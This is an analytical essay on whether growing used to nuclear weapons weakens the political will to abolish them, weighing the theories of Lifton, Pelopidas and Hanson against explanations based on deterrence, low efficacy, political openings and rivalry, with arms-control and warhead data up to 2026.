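# Normalisation of nuclear weapons and the political will to abolish them

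## What the argument says, and the background it needs

Normalisation is the process by which something people once found alarming comes to seem ordinary, expected or permanent. Scholars and campaigners apply the idea to many dangers, especially nuclear weapons. The United States built the first nuclear weapons in 1945, nine states now have them, and almost nobody alive remembers a world without them. Many writers on disarmament argue that this familiarity protects the arsenals, because people who take the weapons for granted do little to oppose them, and governments that meet little opposition have little reason to give them up. On this view, normalisation hinders abolition, which means eliminating all nuclear weapons, as distinct from arms control, which only limits them.

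### The chain

The argument has five links, and each needs its own evidence, although the argument can sound self-evident when put so briefly.

1. A danger becomes routine. The weapons stay in place year after year, no catastrophe follows, and their existence stops being news.
2. People's view of the danger changes. They come to see it as less likely, less wrong or less changeable, or they simply think of it less.
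3. Fewer people mobilise, which here covers marches, petitions, lobbying and voting on the issue.
4. Governments feel less pressure.
5. Governments do not pursue abolition.

The change in people's views can take different forms. Someone may think nuclear war is both likely and monstrous but not protest because it seems pointless. That person lacks political efficacy, the belief that one's own or collective action can change policy. Someone else may believe abolition is possible but hardly ever think about it, which means the issue has low salience for them. Theorists of normalisation have stressed different forms. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton wrote of psychic numbing, a reduced capacity to feel in response to mass death, while the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas writes of nuclear eternity, the assumption that the weapons will always exist. The difference matters in practice because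 a frightening film might rouse a person who underrates the danger but only deepen the gloom of one who already thinks nothing can be done.

An effect also weakens as it passes along a chain of causes. In the simplest linear model, the effect of normalisation on policy equals the product of the effects at the four steps between the five links. If, for illustration, each step passed on half of the change that reached it, about 6 percent of the original change would reach the end (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If any step passed on nothing, normalisation would have no effect on policy through this chain, however strong the other steps were. Even with proof that people have grown used to the bomb, most of the argument would therefore remain unproven.

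Normalisation might work entirely within government, if the officials, officers and analysts who spend their careers managing nuclear weapons come to regard them as permanent and stop presenting abolition to ministers as an option. In that case mass protest would not help much, and studies of protest would miss the mechanism. It is also possible that governments have kept the weapons for eighty years for their own reasons, and that the public now sees them as ordinary because governments kept them. A correlation between public acceptance and the survival of the arsenals would not show which caused the other.

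### Deterrence

Governments justify their nuclear arsenals chiefly by deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. A state considering an attack expects some gain G, but it also faces a probability p that the victim will retaliate and cause it a loss L. By this reasoning, the state should hold back when p × L is larger than G. Nuclear retaliation could destroy whole cities, so L is enormous, and even a modest p should be enough to deter an attack.

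The threat works only if some of the defender's weapons can survive a surprise attack and the attacker believes the defender would fire them. Several nuclear powers put missiles on submarines so that they would survive such an attack. The United States also extends its threat to cover allies, and keeps about 100 nuclear bombs at bases in Europe partly for that purpose.

Supporters of deterrence point out that the great powers have not fought a full-scale war with one another since 1945. The campaign booklet *The case for abolition* gives the standard reply that wars have continued, some involving attacks on nuclear-armed states, and that the long period without nuclear use owes more to luck than to management. The dispute is over why something did not happen, and nobody can test the explanations by rerunning the period without nuclear weapons.

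The booklet also makes a claim that is part of the normalisation argument itself. It says that deterrence theory presents the weapons as "a legitimate and desirable source of security", and that this "impedes disarmament". That may be true, but it raises a difficulty in measuring normalisation. People who have weighed the case for deterrence and found it sound may give a pollster the same answer as people who accept the weapons out of habit and have never thought about it. Only the habitual acceptance is a clear case of normalisation.

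### Possession and use

The word "normalisation" can mean two kinds of acceptance that should not be confused. Normalisation of possession is acceptance that some states keep nuclear weapons and threaten retaliation with them. Normalisation of use is acceptance that armed forces may use them in war as they would other weapons.

Governments can oppose nuclear war without agreeing to give up nuclear weapons, as a recent summit showed. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the full text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they also promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of the weapons. They did not promise to cut their own arsenals, which all three countries are rebuilding. *World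 nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that all nine nuclear-armed states continued to strengthen their forces in 2025.

The example concerns governments, which give up little by making such declarations, and it does not show what their citizens think. But it shows that three very different states found the combination coherent enough to endorse. The combination is not entirely stable, because a deterrent threat is credible only if crews train to carry it out. Anyone who accepts possession for the sake of deterrence therefore also accepts, indirectly, that a government might one day fire. Many people resolve this tension by ruling out only first use, a widely shared prohibition that scholars call the nuclear taboo.

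The argument about abolition is mainly about possession. People who are horrified by any use of nuclear weapons may still see owning them as normal. Their horror may even make ownership easier to accept, because it suggests that nobody will ever fire the weapons.

### What the two treaties require

International law treats the possession of nuclear weapons in two different ways. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, the five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts international inspections of its nuclear materials. In return, these members gain access to civilian nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards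 nuclear disarmament.

Article VI of the NPT sets no deadline. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament as well as begin them, but no court can compel a nuclear power to do so. At later conferences the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers made softer pledges, including a promise to "further diminish the role and significance" of the weapons in their military policies. The European Leadership Network's *Cloudbusting* (2024), a policy brief on the treaty, concluded that they were disregarding this promise. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

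The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which 122 states adopted in 2017 and which took effect in 2021, applies the same rules to all its members. They may not develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let another state station them on their territory. A nuclear-armed state can join after destroying its arsenal, or join first and destroy it on an agreed timetable. None has joined, so the treaty binds none of them. The Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement to the treaty's review conference in New York, credited the TPNW with strengthening norms against nuclear use and testing but judged that it had not put "adequate pressure" on nuclear-armed states.

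The difference between the treaties matters to the normalisation argument. The NPT tolerates possession by five states while they negotiate, and after more than half a century that tolerance can easily look like permanent permission. The TPNW is meant to end that tolerance.

### From 70,000 warheads to 12,000

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Both countries then built weapons rapidly. The American stockpile peaked in the late 1960s, but Soviet production kept the world total rising for another two decades. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running estimate by the Federation of American Scientists, puts the peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. It puts the total at the start of 2026 at about 12,187, a fall of more than four-fifths.

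Most of the fall came in the 1990s, as the Cold War ended. Kristensen and colleagues reject officials' frequent claim that current or recent agreements produced it. The total still shrinks slightly each year, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they retired long ago. The number available to armed forces is rising. In January 2026 it was about 9,745, roughly 130 more than a year earlier by Kristensen and Korda's estimate, though part of the difference comes from a revised estimate of Russian forces. The usable total rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

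| State | Warheads available to the military | Total, including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| World | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Kristensen and colleagues estimated these figures for early 2026, and those for the more secretive states are highly uncertain. Secrecy is also growing. Britain stopped publishing stockpile figures in 2021, and France announced in early 2026 that it would do the same.

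Procurement plans give some idea of how long governments expect to keep the weapons. According to Kristensen and Korda, delays to Sentinel, the planned replacement for America's land-based nuclear missiles, will keep the present missiles in service until at least 2050. The Sentinel programme continues even though its projected cost has risen by about 81 percent. Britain has raised its ceiling from 225 warheads to 260. China has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, but far fewer warheads to put on them. These plans are good evidence that governments treat possession as permanent, but they don't show why.

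### US-Russian limits at the end of 2026

Russia and the United States own about 86 percent of the world's nuclear warheads. New START, the last treaty to limit how many they could deploy, took effect in 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads (Drozdenko, *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*, 2026). Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the two largest arsenals are now without caps for the first time in more than half a century.

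Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had offered to keep observing New START's central limits informally. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reported that the treaty lapsed without an American response. The day before, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had said that any real arms control must now include China. Kimball (2026), in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, criticised this position for making talks with Russia depend on a three-way deal.

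The Shenzhen summit has so far not broken the deadlock. President Donald Trump spoke there of exploring reductions, but the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) noted that no negotiations were under way in any format. It also compared this with 2022, when the same three states, with Britain and France, had at least named a world without nuclear weapons as their ultimate goal. The Shenzhen text names no such goal. A day after the summit, the Moscow newspaper Kommersant, in *Ryabkov* (2026), quoted Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, as saying he saw no grounds to expect formal talks, with Washington alone or with China included.

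### Approval is not political will

*The case for abolition* cites polls that show strong public support for abolition around the world, including in nuclear-armed countries, and concludes that governments are defying their citizens. The polls can also be read less dramatically, because expressing approval requires nothing further of people, and a voter can sincerely favour abolition without ever choosing a candidate because of it.

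Political will is the readiness of governments to accept the serious sacrifices and risks that abolition involves. A government would have to give up its retaliatory threat, open secret sites to foreign inspectors, reassure allies who relied on its protection, and live with the risk that a rival had hidden a few bombs. Political will can easily be low even when public approval of abolition is high, because supporters must also mobilise and put pressure on their governments. A poll therefore cannot refute the normalisation argument by finding a large majority for abolition, or establish it by finding a small one.

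South Africa shows the reverse combination. It is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then eliminated them all. Its government dismantled six finished bombs around 1990 and told the public only in 1993. Officials had the will to disarm without a mass campaign, which was unlikely to form while the weapons were officially secret. Public pressure is therefore not always necessary, although South Africa had a small, secret arsenal and was changing its whole system of government, so its situation was very different from that of the United States or Russia.

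### What would count against the argument

The survival of nuclear weapons is not enough to show that normalisation weakens the political will to abolish them, because every rival explanation also predicts their survival. Cases where familiarity with the weapons changed but opposition to them did not, or the reverse, would be more useful evidence.

If governments can ban, within a few years, a weapon that armies have treated as ordinary for decades, then long acceptance is a weaker barrier to abolition than the argument implies. How much weaker would depend on the weapon. Generals give up weapons they can do without, so a fair comparison with nuclear weapons has to allow for military value.

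The return of fear offers a sharper test of the argument. If routine keeps people quiet, then threats, crises and lapsed treaties should break the routine and increase support for abolition. If frightened people instead ask for bigger arsenals, missile defences or a nuclear-armed ally, then their earlier calm was not what kept them from supporting abolition. This second response is plausible because countries usually want nuclear weapons out of fear of a rival's.

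Researchers could also find that a middle step of the argument is false. People who regard nuclear weapons as a fact of life might protest as readily as those who do not, or governments might change nothing in response to enormous demonstrations. In either case, normalisation would be real but politically unimportant.

An early attempt at abolition failed before nuclear weapons had become normal. In 1946, when the bomb was less than a year old, the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international authority take control of atomic energy, after which the United States would give up its own weapons. The Soviet Union refused to accept inspections until the United States disarmed, which the United States refused to do before inspections began, so the plan failed. Distrust between the two governments was enough to defeat abolition while the shock of Hiroshima was still fresh.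 This is strong evidence against any claim that normalisation is the main obstacle. Familiarity may still have made abolition harder since then by reducing the number of people who press for it.

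## Theories of why people accept the danger, and rival explanations

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the failed American plan of 1946 to the United Nations, had a theory of normalisation by December of that year. In a speech quoted in *From Activism to Apathy*, Boyer's (1984) history of American indifference to the bomb, he warned that time accustoms people to existing conditions, which "by familiarity, seem less and less threatening". On this account, a warning loses its force if it is repeated and nothing happens, and should regain it when something about the warning changes.

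Later theorists thought habituation was too simple an explanation for people's calm about such a great danger. Lifton looked for a deeper cause in the mind, Pelopidas in how people picture the future, and the political scientist Marianne Hanson in how governments behave. Their critics offer simpler explanations. People may have judged that the weapons keep the peace or that protest is useless, and governments may keep the weapons whatever people think.

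### Lifton: from Hiroshima to whole societies

Lifton began studying the survivors of Hiroshima in 1962, seventeen years after the bombing. In a memoir quoted in *Beyond the “Empire of Trauma”*, an article on Cold War psychology, he recalled that nobody had yet attempted a comprehensive psychological study of the event. He concluded that survivors had carried on by ceasing to feel, which he called psychic numbing. The psychologist Paul Slovic later used the term more narrowly, for people's weak response to large death tolls.

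Lifton then applied the idea to people who had never seen a nuclear explosion. In Boyer's account of his reasoning, people can accept their own death partly because they expect something of themselves to live on in their children, their work or the natural world. Lifton called this symbolic immortality. A nuclear war could destroy all three at once. Unable to face that loss, people suppress the knowledge and deaden their feelings so they can carry on with their lives. The dread remains, but because they do not feel it, they do not act on it.

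The theory depends mostly on extending what Lifton found in survivors to everyone else. *War Begets War* (Lifton, Crawford and Evangelista, 2025), an interview published after Lifton's death, discusses how he did this. He interviewed individuals, looked for what he called shared themes, and treated those themes as a guide to the whole group. That is reasonable when everyone in the group has lived through the same event, as Hiroshima's survivors had, but Americans in the 1960s shared only the prospect of nuclear war. An office worker who never thinks about missiles may be suppressing dread, or may just see nothing that brings missiles to mind. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank gave the second, simpler explanation in 1967, arguing that people scarcely think of the missiles because nobody can see, feel, taste or smell them.

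If Lifton was right, there should be some signs of the dread. Boyer found scattered signs in nightmares and fantasies, especially among the young. He also cited the great power failure of November 1965, when many people in the north-eastern United States jumped to the conclusion that a nuclear war had begun. But he called the evidence on subconscious fear fragmentary, and the blackout is ambiguous because, three years after the Cuban missile crisis, people could make that guess without having suppressed any fear.

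In 1982, Lifton and the legal scholar Richard Falk defined nuclearism as a "psychological, political, and military dependence on nuclear weapons", which people embrace as a solution to many kinds of problems, above all insecurity (quoted in Ritchie, *A contestation of nuclear ontologies*). Numbing is meant to explain why people fail to oppose the weapons, while nuclearism is meant to explain why some people come to want more of them. Ritchie uses the term for a whole set of ideas that pass for common sense in nuclear-armed states, including the idea that predatory rivals make the weapons permanently necessary.

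Numbing alone does not explain the behaviour of strategists and weapons designers well, because they think about nuclear war every working day. To explain them, Lifton used the idea of doubling from his study of Nazi doctors, in which a person forms a second, partly separate self that does the job. The strategist's conscience becomes tied to the work, so he feels a duty to do it well and little guilt about its purpose. Lifton insisted that he was comparing a mental mechanism, not equating the people. The writer Ian Buruma, who debated him in The New York Review of Books in 1991, thought the differences made the parallel irrelevant. Buruma wrote that many of the Nazi doctors believed killing Jews was necessary, while nobody had shown that nuclear scientists thought killing Russians was good in itself.

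By the 1980s Lifton also held that authorities taught people to be calm. *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction* (Lifton, 1987) describes a "nuclear normality" that officials and professionals impose by defining how a sensible person thinks about the bomb. By their definition, the normal citizen joins in rational planning for nuclear war and the protester is emotional. One of his examples is a panel set up in 1956 by the National Security Council and the Federal Civil Defense Administration, in which psychiatrists and other doctors took an active part. It was to assess whether Americans who knew that an enemy could annihilate them would still support policies that risked nuclear war. The panel reported that stressing annihilation made people want to avoid nuclear war "no matter what the cost", and recommended a large programme of calm local discussions.

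The report is good evidence that some official advisers wanted a calmer public. It also shows that they expected fear to produce opposition, which is a premise of the normalisation argument. But it does little to show that they succeeded, because the historian William Vandercook, on whose research Lifton relied, found that the government never carried out the programme.

Lifton's later examples are harder to interpret. In 1983 a Harvard study group concluded that "living with nuclear weapons is our only hope", which Lifton called scandalous. But the group was making an argument, which a reader could accept after thinking it over. Lifton saw a further wave of normality in the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles, because it encouraged people to relax and feel safe. By his own account, though, early support for the plan came from public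 revulsion at nuclear weapons. People who had fully accepted the danger would have had little reason to want a shield.

### Boyer's and Bethe's objections to numbing

Boyer objected that numbing was "not time-specific" and so could not explain why public concern and protest rose and fell. In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 the figure was 16 percent, and the protest movement had collapsed. It revived around 1980. If numbing comes from the mind's inability to face extinction, it should have been about as strong in 1959 as in 1965. Boyer proposed five more specific causes for the quiet years, including reassuring treaties and the Vietnam War.

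If numbing is constant, it cannot explain why the public is more alarmed in one year than in another, but it may still matter in both. It could determine how hard the public is to rouse, while events determine when it is roused. Boyer partly accepts this, writing that the culture had encouraged the individual's tendency to numbing in some periods and worked against it in others.

Lifton himself argued that numbing is not constant. In *Beyond psychic numbing* (1982), he found hope in an emerging public awareness that was contributing to the movement against nuclear arms. Forty years later, in a conversation about the war in Ukraine, he and Carroll discussed why complacency keeps coming back. Lifton said that authorities often encourage numbing and that protest movements help people break out of it. He added that complacency is "never as great as it may appear", so awareness can return quickly.

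This answer meets Boyer's objection but makes the theory harder to test. If numbing can rise and fall, researchers need a way to measure it that does not depend on protest. Otherwise they will take years with little protest as proof that people are numb and years with much protest as proof that the numbing has eased, and no year could count against the theory.

Lifton and Eric Markusen argued in *The genocidal mentality* (1990) that a deeper sense of belonging to a single species would enable people to renounce nuclearism. The physicist Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the Second World War, made a more basic complaint in his review of the book that year. He thought politics was a more important motive than anything in the psychology of weapons professionals. The United States built the atomic bomb in a race against Germany, and developed the hydrogen bomb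 out of fear that the Soviet Union would do so. Bethe considered avoiding nuclear war a political problem that psychological analysis could not solve.

Bethe knew the builders' motives first-hand, and the failure of the 1946 plan supports him. But his examples explain why a government built the weapons, while numbing is supposed to explain why the public later put up with them, so both explanations could be true. Political motives also depend on what people believe about their enemies, and those beliefs can be wrong. Germany turned out to be nowhere near having a bomb. Lifton made a related point in his exchange with Buruma, writing that in interviews strategists combined the stated aim of deterrence with images of American superiority and a feeling that technology had to advance.

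Lifton had already conceded part of Bethe's case in 1987, when he wrote that a sense of belonging to one species would not by itself remove a single weapon. He claimed that changes of mind can reach decision-makers. The example he gave Carroll was the international physicians' movement of the 1980s. Its Soviet leader, the cardiologist Yevgeny Chazov, passed its papers on the medical effects of nuclear war to his friend Mikhail Gorbachev. Lifton took part in the movement, so he was not a neutral witness. If he was right about its influence, though, it affected policy through one receptive leader, which falls well short of curing a whole society of numbness.

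### Pelopidas: a future that always contains the weapons

Pelopidas's theory is less exposed to Boyer's objection because it specifies when attitudes changed. In *The Birth of Nuclear Eternity* (2021), he rejects the idea that people have always thought nuclear weapons were here to stay. He places the change in the 1960s, usually remembered as a decade of liberation, and argues that the range of political futures then shrank sharply. Nuclear weapons came to seem like part of nature, so they were no longer something that citizens of a democracy could choose to have or not have.

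To demand that a government abolish something, people must be able to imagine the world without it and some way of getting there. If they cannot do this for nuclear weapons, they can only ask how to manage them safely. *Post-nuclear worldmaking and counter-hegemony* (Vaughan, 2024) quotes Pelopidas's description of this as a form of "presentism" that "slowly but surely entrenches nuclear weapons in the world". This does not require people to feel numb, since a person could be thoroughly frightened of nuclear war and still ask only for better management.

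Pelopidas identifies three ways in which the future without nuclear weapons goes missing:

- It may be absent, so that nobody describes such a future at all. The declaration from the Shenzhen summit, with no mention of abolition, fits this pattern.
- It may be inconsistent, so that the picture contradicts itself. An example would be a "disarmed" world in which every major power kept bomb parts ready for assembly.
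- It may be disconnected, so that the picture makes sense but nothing joins it to the present. Leaders who call abolition their ultimate goal, and name no step towards it, are offering a future of this kind.

The examples in the list only illustrate the categories, but they suggest that each gap needs a different remedy. An absent future needs to be described, an inconsistent one needs better design, and a disconnected one needs a timetable. Vaughan thinks scholars and campaigners have neglected the first task, writing a great deal about how to dismantle and verify arsenals but hardly anything about what life would be like afterwards. He proposes that they build detailed scenarios of many possible disarmed worlds, including ones that now sound utopian.

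The dating fits Boyer's finding that American activism collapsed after 1963. It fits less well with the 1968 NPT, which promised disarmament, or with the events of 1986, when Reagan and Gorbachev, who between them controlled nearly all the world's warheads, seriously discussed eliminating them. Carroll and Lifton cite that episode as proof of what is possible. Nuclear eternity had evidently not stopped the two men with the most power to act from imagining disarmament. The theory may still hold for most officials and citizens, and Lifton blamed bureaucrats for overtaking the two leaders. But Pelopidas needs to show that people who cannot picture a disarmed world are less willing to work for one. They might equally well have stopped picturing it because governments kept refusing to disarm.

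### Hanson: normality by design

Hanson makes the stronger claim that nuclear weapons were normalised on purpose. *New book* (2022), the University of Queensland's summary of Hanson's *Challenging Nuclearism*, describes a "deliberate 'normalisation'" that has lasted more than seventy years. In this account, a small group in each nuclear-armed state keeps close control of nuclear decisions and treats the weapons as a matter of high strategy, and the discussion leaves out what they do to human bodies and cities. Writing for the book's publisher, Manchester University Press, Hanson argues that governments have conditioned their populations to resign themselves to annihilation or to remain "blissfully unaware" of the danger.

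Both halves of the mechanism, closed decisions and official intent, have some support. Boyer quotes the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in the mid-1960s that only technical elites had the knowledge needed to judge nuclear strategy, and who thought Congress and the people kept little more than the illusion of deciding. As evidence of intent, Boyer found American documents from 1959 about *On the Beach*, a film in which the last survivors of a nuclear war choose suicide over death from radiation. The State Department and the US Information Agency warned that the film's emotional force might lead audiences to think of "radical solutions". Together with the 1956 panel, these documents show that officials worried about losing control of how people saw the weapons, but this evidence covers only the United States in the 1950s.

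It does not show a deliberate policy across nine very different states and eight decades. Governments also have other reasons for secrecy, such as hiding the location of submarines, and secrecy can keep the public ignorant without anyone intending it to. The summary's claim that people are "only now" seriously questioning normalisation is also hard to reconcile with the mass campaigns of the late 1950s and the 1980s.

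Hanson's account also groups people who are unaware of the danger with people who are resigned to it, though the two need different treatment. A campaign about burns, radiation and famine could inform those who are unaware, but those who are resigned already know about the danger, and more of the same information may not change their attitude. Hanson puts most hope in diplomacy and civil society, which recast nuclear weapons as a humanitarian question and produced the TPNW. If the theory is right, acceptance should fall wherever governments open their decisions to scrutiny and people learn what the weapons do.

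### Acceptance as a reasoned judgement

Many people who accept nuclear weapons would reject every diagnosis above. They say they have considered the danger and concluded that the weapons make war less likely. Bernard Brodie, a political scientist at Yale, laid the foundations of this view in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946). Brodie thought that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars, but that the bomb meant it now had to be preventing them. The date matters because he was writing within a year of Hiroshima, before anyone could have grown used to the bomb.

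Kenneth Waltz, a leading international relations theorist, took the argument further in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). He argued that leaders start wars when they think they can win with tolerable losses. With conventional weapons they often miscalculate, because the outcome depends on many things they cannot foresee. Nuclear weapons remove much of that uncertainty, since even a badly informed leader can see that losing several cities would outweigh any gain. Waltz concluded that their slow spread to more states might make the world more peaceful, a view that most supporters of deterrence do not share.

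Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop deterrence theory, raised a different problem in the 2009 essay *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* Governments that destroyed their warheads would still know how to make them. Schelling argued that in a disarmed world, a dozen or so states would keep plans to rebuild their arsenals quickly and to strike one another's facilities first. Any serious crisis would start a race to rearm, and whoever finished first could coerce or attack the rest. Schelling did not think such a world would obviously be safer than one in which a few states keep secure arsenals. Abolitionists can reply that a race lasting weeks or months leaves more time for diplomacy than missiles that arrive in half an hour, and that a shared ability to rebuild would deter cheating. Still, anyone who proposes abolition has to answer Schelling's argument, and people who find the answers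 unconvincing have been persuaded by reasoning rather than numbed to the danger.

Buruma gave Lifton a moral argument for keeping nuclear weapons. If democracies gave up theirs, dictatorships might not follow, and he did not want to live on the dictatorships' terms. He thought the nuclear balance had probably prevented a devastating war, but admitted that he could not prove it. William Walker, a scholar of international relations whose work Vaughan criticises, defends the arrangement in which a few states rely on nuclear deterrence and the rest abstain from nuclear weapons. He recognises that it is unequal but considers it the best available protection against catastrophe.

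Much of the disagreement depends on how far ahead people look. If the chance of nuclear war were a constant 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one such war within a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it would be about 10 percent. Vaughan argues that reliance on deterrence guarantees that somebody will eventually use the weapons, which follows if the yearly risk never falls towards zero. But nobody knows the true yearly risk, or how it compares with the risk of war between great powers that had disarmed. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is tiny, and the risk of ordinary great-power war large, can accept deterrence without any failure of feeling or imagination.

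Lifton did not allow for this possibility. In *War Begets War* he calls the thinking behind deterrence "a form of nuclearism", which treats the best argument for the weapons as a symptom of dependence on them. If opponents' reasons are classified this way, they can neither refute the theory nor improve it. It would be fairer to look at when people's acceptance changes. If they accept the weapons for a reason, they should be able to give it, and their acceptance should weaken when the threat recedes or when they learn of accidents and false alarms. Acceptance out of habit should hardly change in either case. Governments, at least, do respond to threats. *Opposing Trends* (Erästö and Cronberg 2018), a SIPRI paper, reports that NATO members placed more value on nuclear deterrence after Russia annexed Crimea.

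### Quiet people who have accepted nothing

People can also keep quiet about weapons they think neither necessary nor normal. The simplest reason is that protest looks like a waste of time. Suppose someone would give a million dollars to see nuclear weapons abolished, but thinks that joining the campaign would raise its chance of success by one in ten million. Joining is then worth ten cents to that person ($1,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000), which is less than the cost of travelling to a march.

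Individuals have even less influence because the problem is international. A British citizen can vote only in Britain, and even a campaign that won completely there would remove less than 2 percent of the world's warheads. Such a person may stay at home because they judge correctly how little they can change. This explanation fits survey data from the 1980s, in which the psychologist Susan Fiske found that activists stood out for their belief that action could work.

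This explanation overlaps with nuclear eternity, since someone who thinks the weapons are permanent will also think protest is futile. The two accounts differ on whether that belief is correct. Pelopidas regards it as a product of the 1960s that people could unlearn, while on the efficacy account people have noticed how governments behave. But if people acted only when they expected to change the outcome, hardly anyone would march or vote, and millions do. Many of them act because they think it is right or because their friends are going, and feelings about the weapons could still affect how many people protest.

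David Meyer, a sociologist of protest movements, also thinks that the public's state of mind explains little about when people mobilise. Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, agrees that most people find it astonishingly easy to forget about nuclear weapons. But he observes that some activists are always at work, in good years and bad, so the puzzle is why the wider public occasionally joins them. His answer has four steps:

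1. In normal times experts disagree about nuclear policy, but each faction trusts that officials will listen to it and avoid gross mistakes.
2. A new weapon, a failed treaty or a change of government destroys that trust. The experts and politicians who are losing the argument inside government appeal to the public, because a wider fight gives them a better chance.
3. Their support makes the activists' case more credible, and churches, schools and professional bodies join in.
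4. The government makes some concession, such as a return to arms control talks. The problem no longer seems so urgent, the coalition breaks up, and protest declines.

Meyer argues that protest fades because institutions appear to be coping with the problem, even when they have not solved it. He rejects the common view that people simply grow tired. When people march for abolition, governments respond with arms control, and that is enough for most of the marchers to stop protesting. Meyer counts such outcomes as partial victories, but abolitionists might reasonably think they explain the failure to achieve abolition better than public apathy does.

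A case from 2023 shows how hard it is to choose between the theories. On the eve of the Hiroshima anniversary, activists marched to the Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, while a big-budget film about J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, was in the news. Meyer could see no more than a couple of dozen marchers in the photographs. He would attribute the low turnout to the lack of a political opening, but Lifton could attribute it to numbing. The turnout suggests that publicity alone is not enough to draw people to a protest. Meyer's theory has a weakness, because a historian who knows that a protest wave occurred can nearly always find some quarrel among experts just before it. To test the theory properly, someone would have to identify the quarrels first and then count how many led to protest.

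### Arsenals that do not depend on the public

Public opinion may not affect the outcome, though all the explanations so far assume that it does. According to the argument from rivalry, two governments that fear each other are enough to prevent disarmament, whatever their citizens think. For each government, the worst outcome is to disarm while the other secretly keeps its weapons. If each would most like to be the only one armed, both will keep their weapons whatever the other does. Even if each would prefer that both disarm, they could still fail to do so because neither can be sure of the other, which is roughly what happened in 1946.

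Governments describe their own position in these terms. Erästö and Cronberg quote a joint statement that the United States, Britain and France issued in July 2017 in response to the TPNW. The three governments said that a ban could not eliminate a single weapon unless it dealt with the security concerns that "continue to make nuclear deterrence necessary". Erästö and Cronberg note that North Korea defends its own arsenal with the same logic. Any state that feels threatened can therefore make this argument, and the fact that many governments make it does not show that they believe it.

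Past spending also makes disarmament harder. A new missile or submarine lasts for decades, so each round of modernisation commits later governments, which Erästö and Cronberg call an additional political obstacle to disarmament. Companies, laboratories and whole regions come to depend on the work. The survival of the American Sentinel missile programme despite its soaring cost fits this account, but it fits equally well with the government believing it needs the missiles. That second explanation would also predict that the deepest cuts would come when rivalry eased, as they did at the end of the Cold War. Boyer doubted that the arms industry had the power to shape public attitudes, despite its interest in doing so, and he pointed out that its influence, like numbing, was too steady to explain the rise and fall of protest. A steady influence could still help explain why the arsenals have survived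 through both active and quiet decades.

There is some evidence that legitimacy matters to governments. In October 2016 the United States sent its NATO allies a memo, quoted by Erästö and Cronberg, urging them to vote against starting negotiations on the TPNW and warning that efforts to "delegitimize nuclear deterrence" were at odds with the alliance's basic policies. A government that thought attitudes were irrelevant would be unlikely to send such a memo. But the memo was meant to stop allied governments from supporting the negotiations, and it does not show that the US government feared its own voters.

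### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can be told apart by what should increase opposition to the weapons, and by what evidence would count against each of them.

| Explanation | Why opposition is weak | What should strengthen it | What would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Long repetition without disaster dulls alarm | A new kind of warning or a crisis | Crises leave people as calm as before |
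| Psychic numbing | People suppress a dread they cannot bear | Movements that help people face the danger | People who feel little dread protest as much as those who feel a lot |
| Nuclear eternity | People cannot picture a world without the weapons, or a way to reach it | A believable route to such a world | People who can picture one are no readier to act |
| Constructed normality | A few people control decisions and keep the human effects out of view | Open decisions and facts about victims | Well-informed people accept the weapons just as readily |
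| Reasoned deterrence | People judge that the weapons prevent war | A weaker threat, or signs that deterrence is failing | People cannot give reasons, or ignore evidence against them |
| Low efficacy | People think protest cannot succeed | Visible victories | Hopeful people are as inactive as hopeless ones |
| Political openings | Experts and politicians trust the policy process | An open split among them | Large movements arise without any split |
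| Rivalry and investment | Opposition may be strong, but governments do not need to heed it | Nothing in particular; arsenals shrink when rivalry eases | Public pressure brings deep cuts while rivalry continues |

Some of these explanations can be true together. Rivalry could be why the arsenals persist, while numbing is why few people protest. In that case, overcoming the numbness would lead to more protest but leave the arsenals in place. Other explanations have conflicting implications for campaigners. If habituation is the cause, they should sound a louder alarm, but if low efficacy is the cause, alarm will achieve little without a plausible plan.

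### How a small change could stop or start a movement

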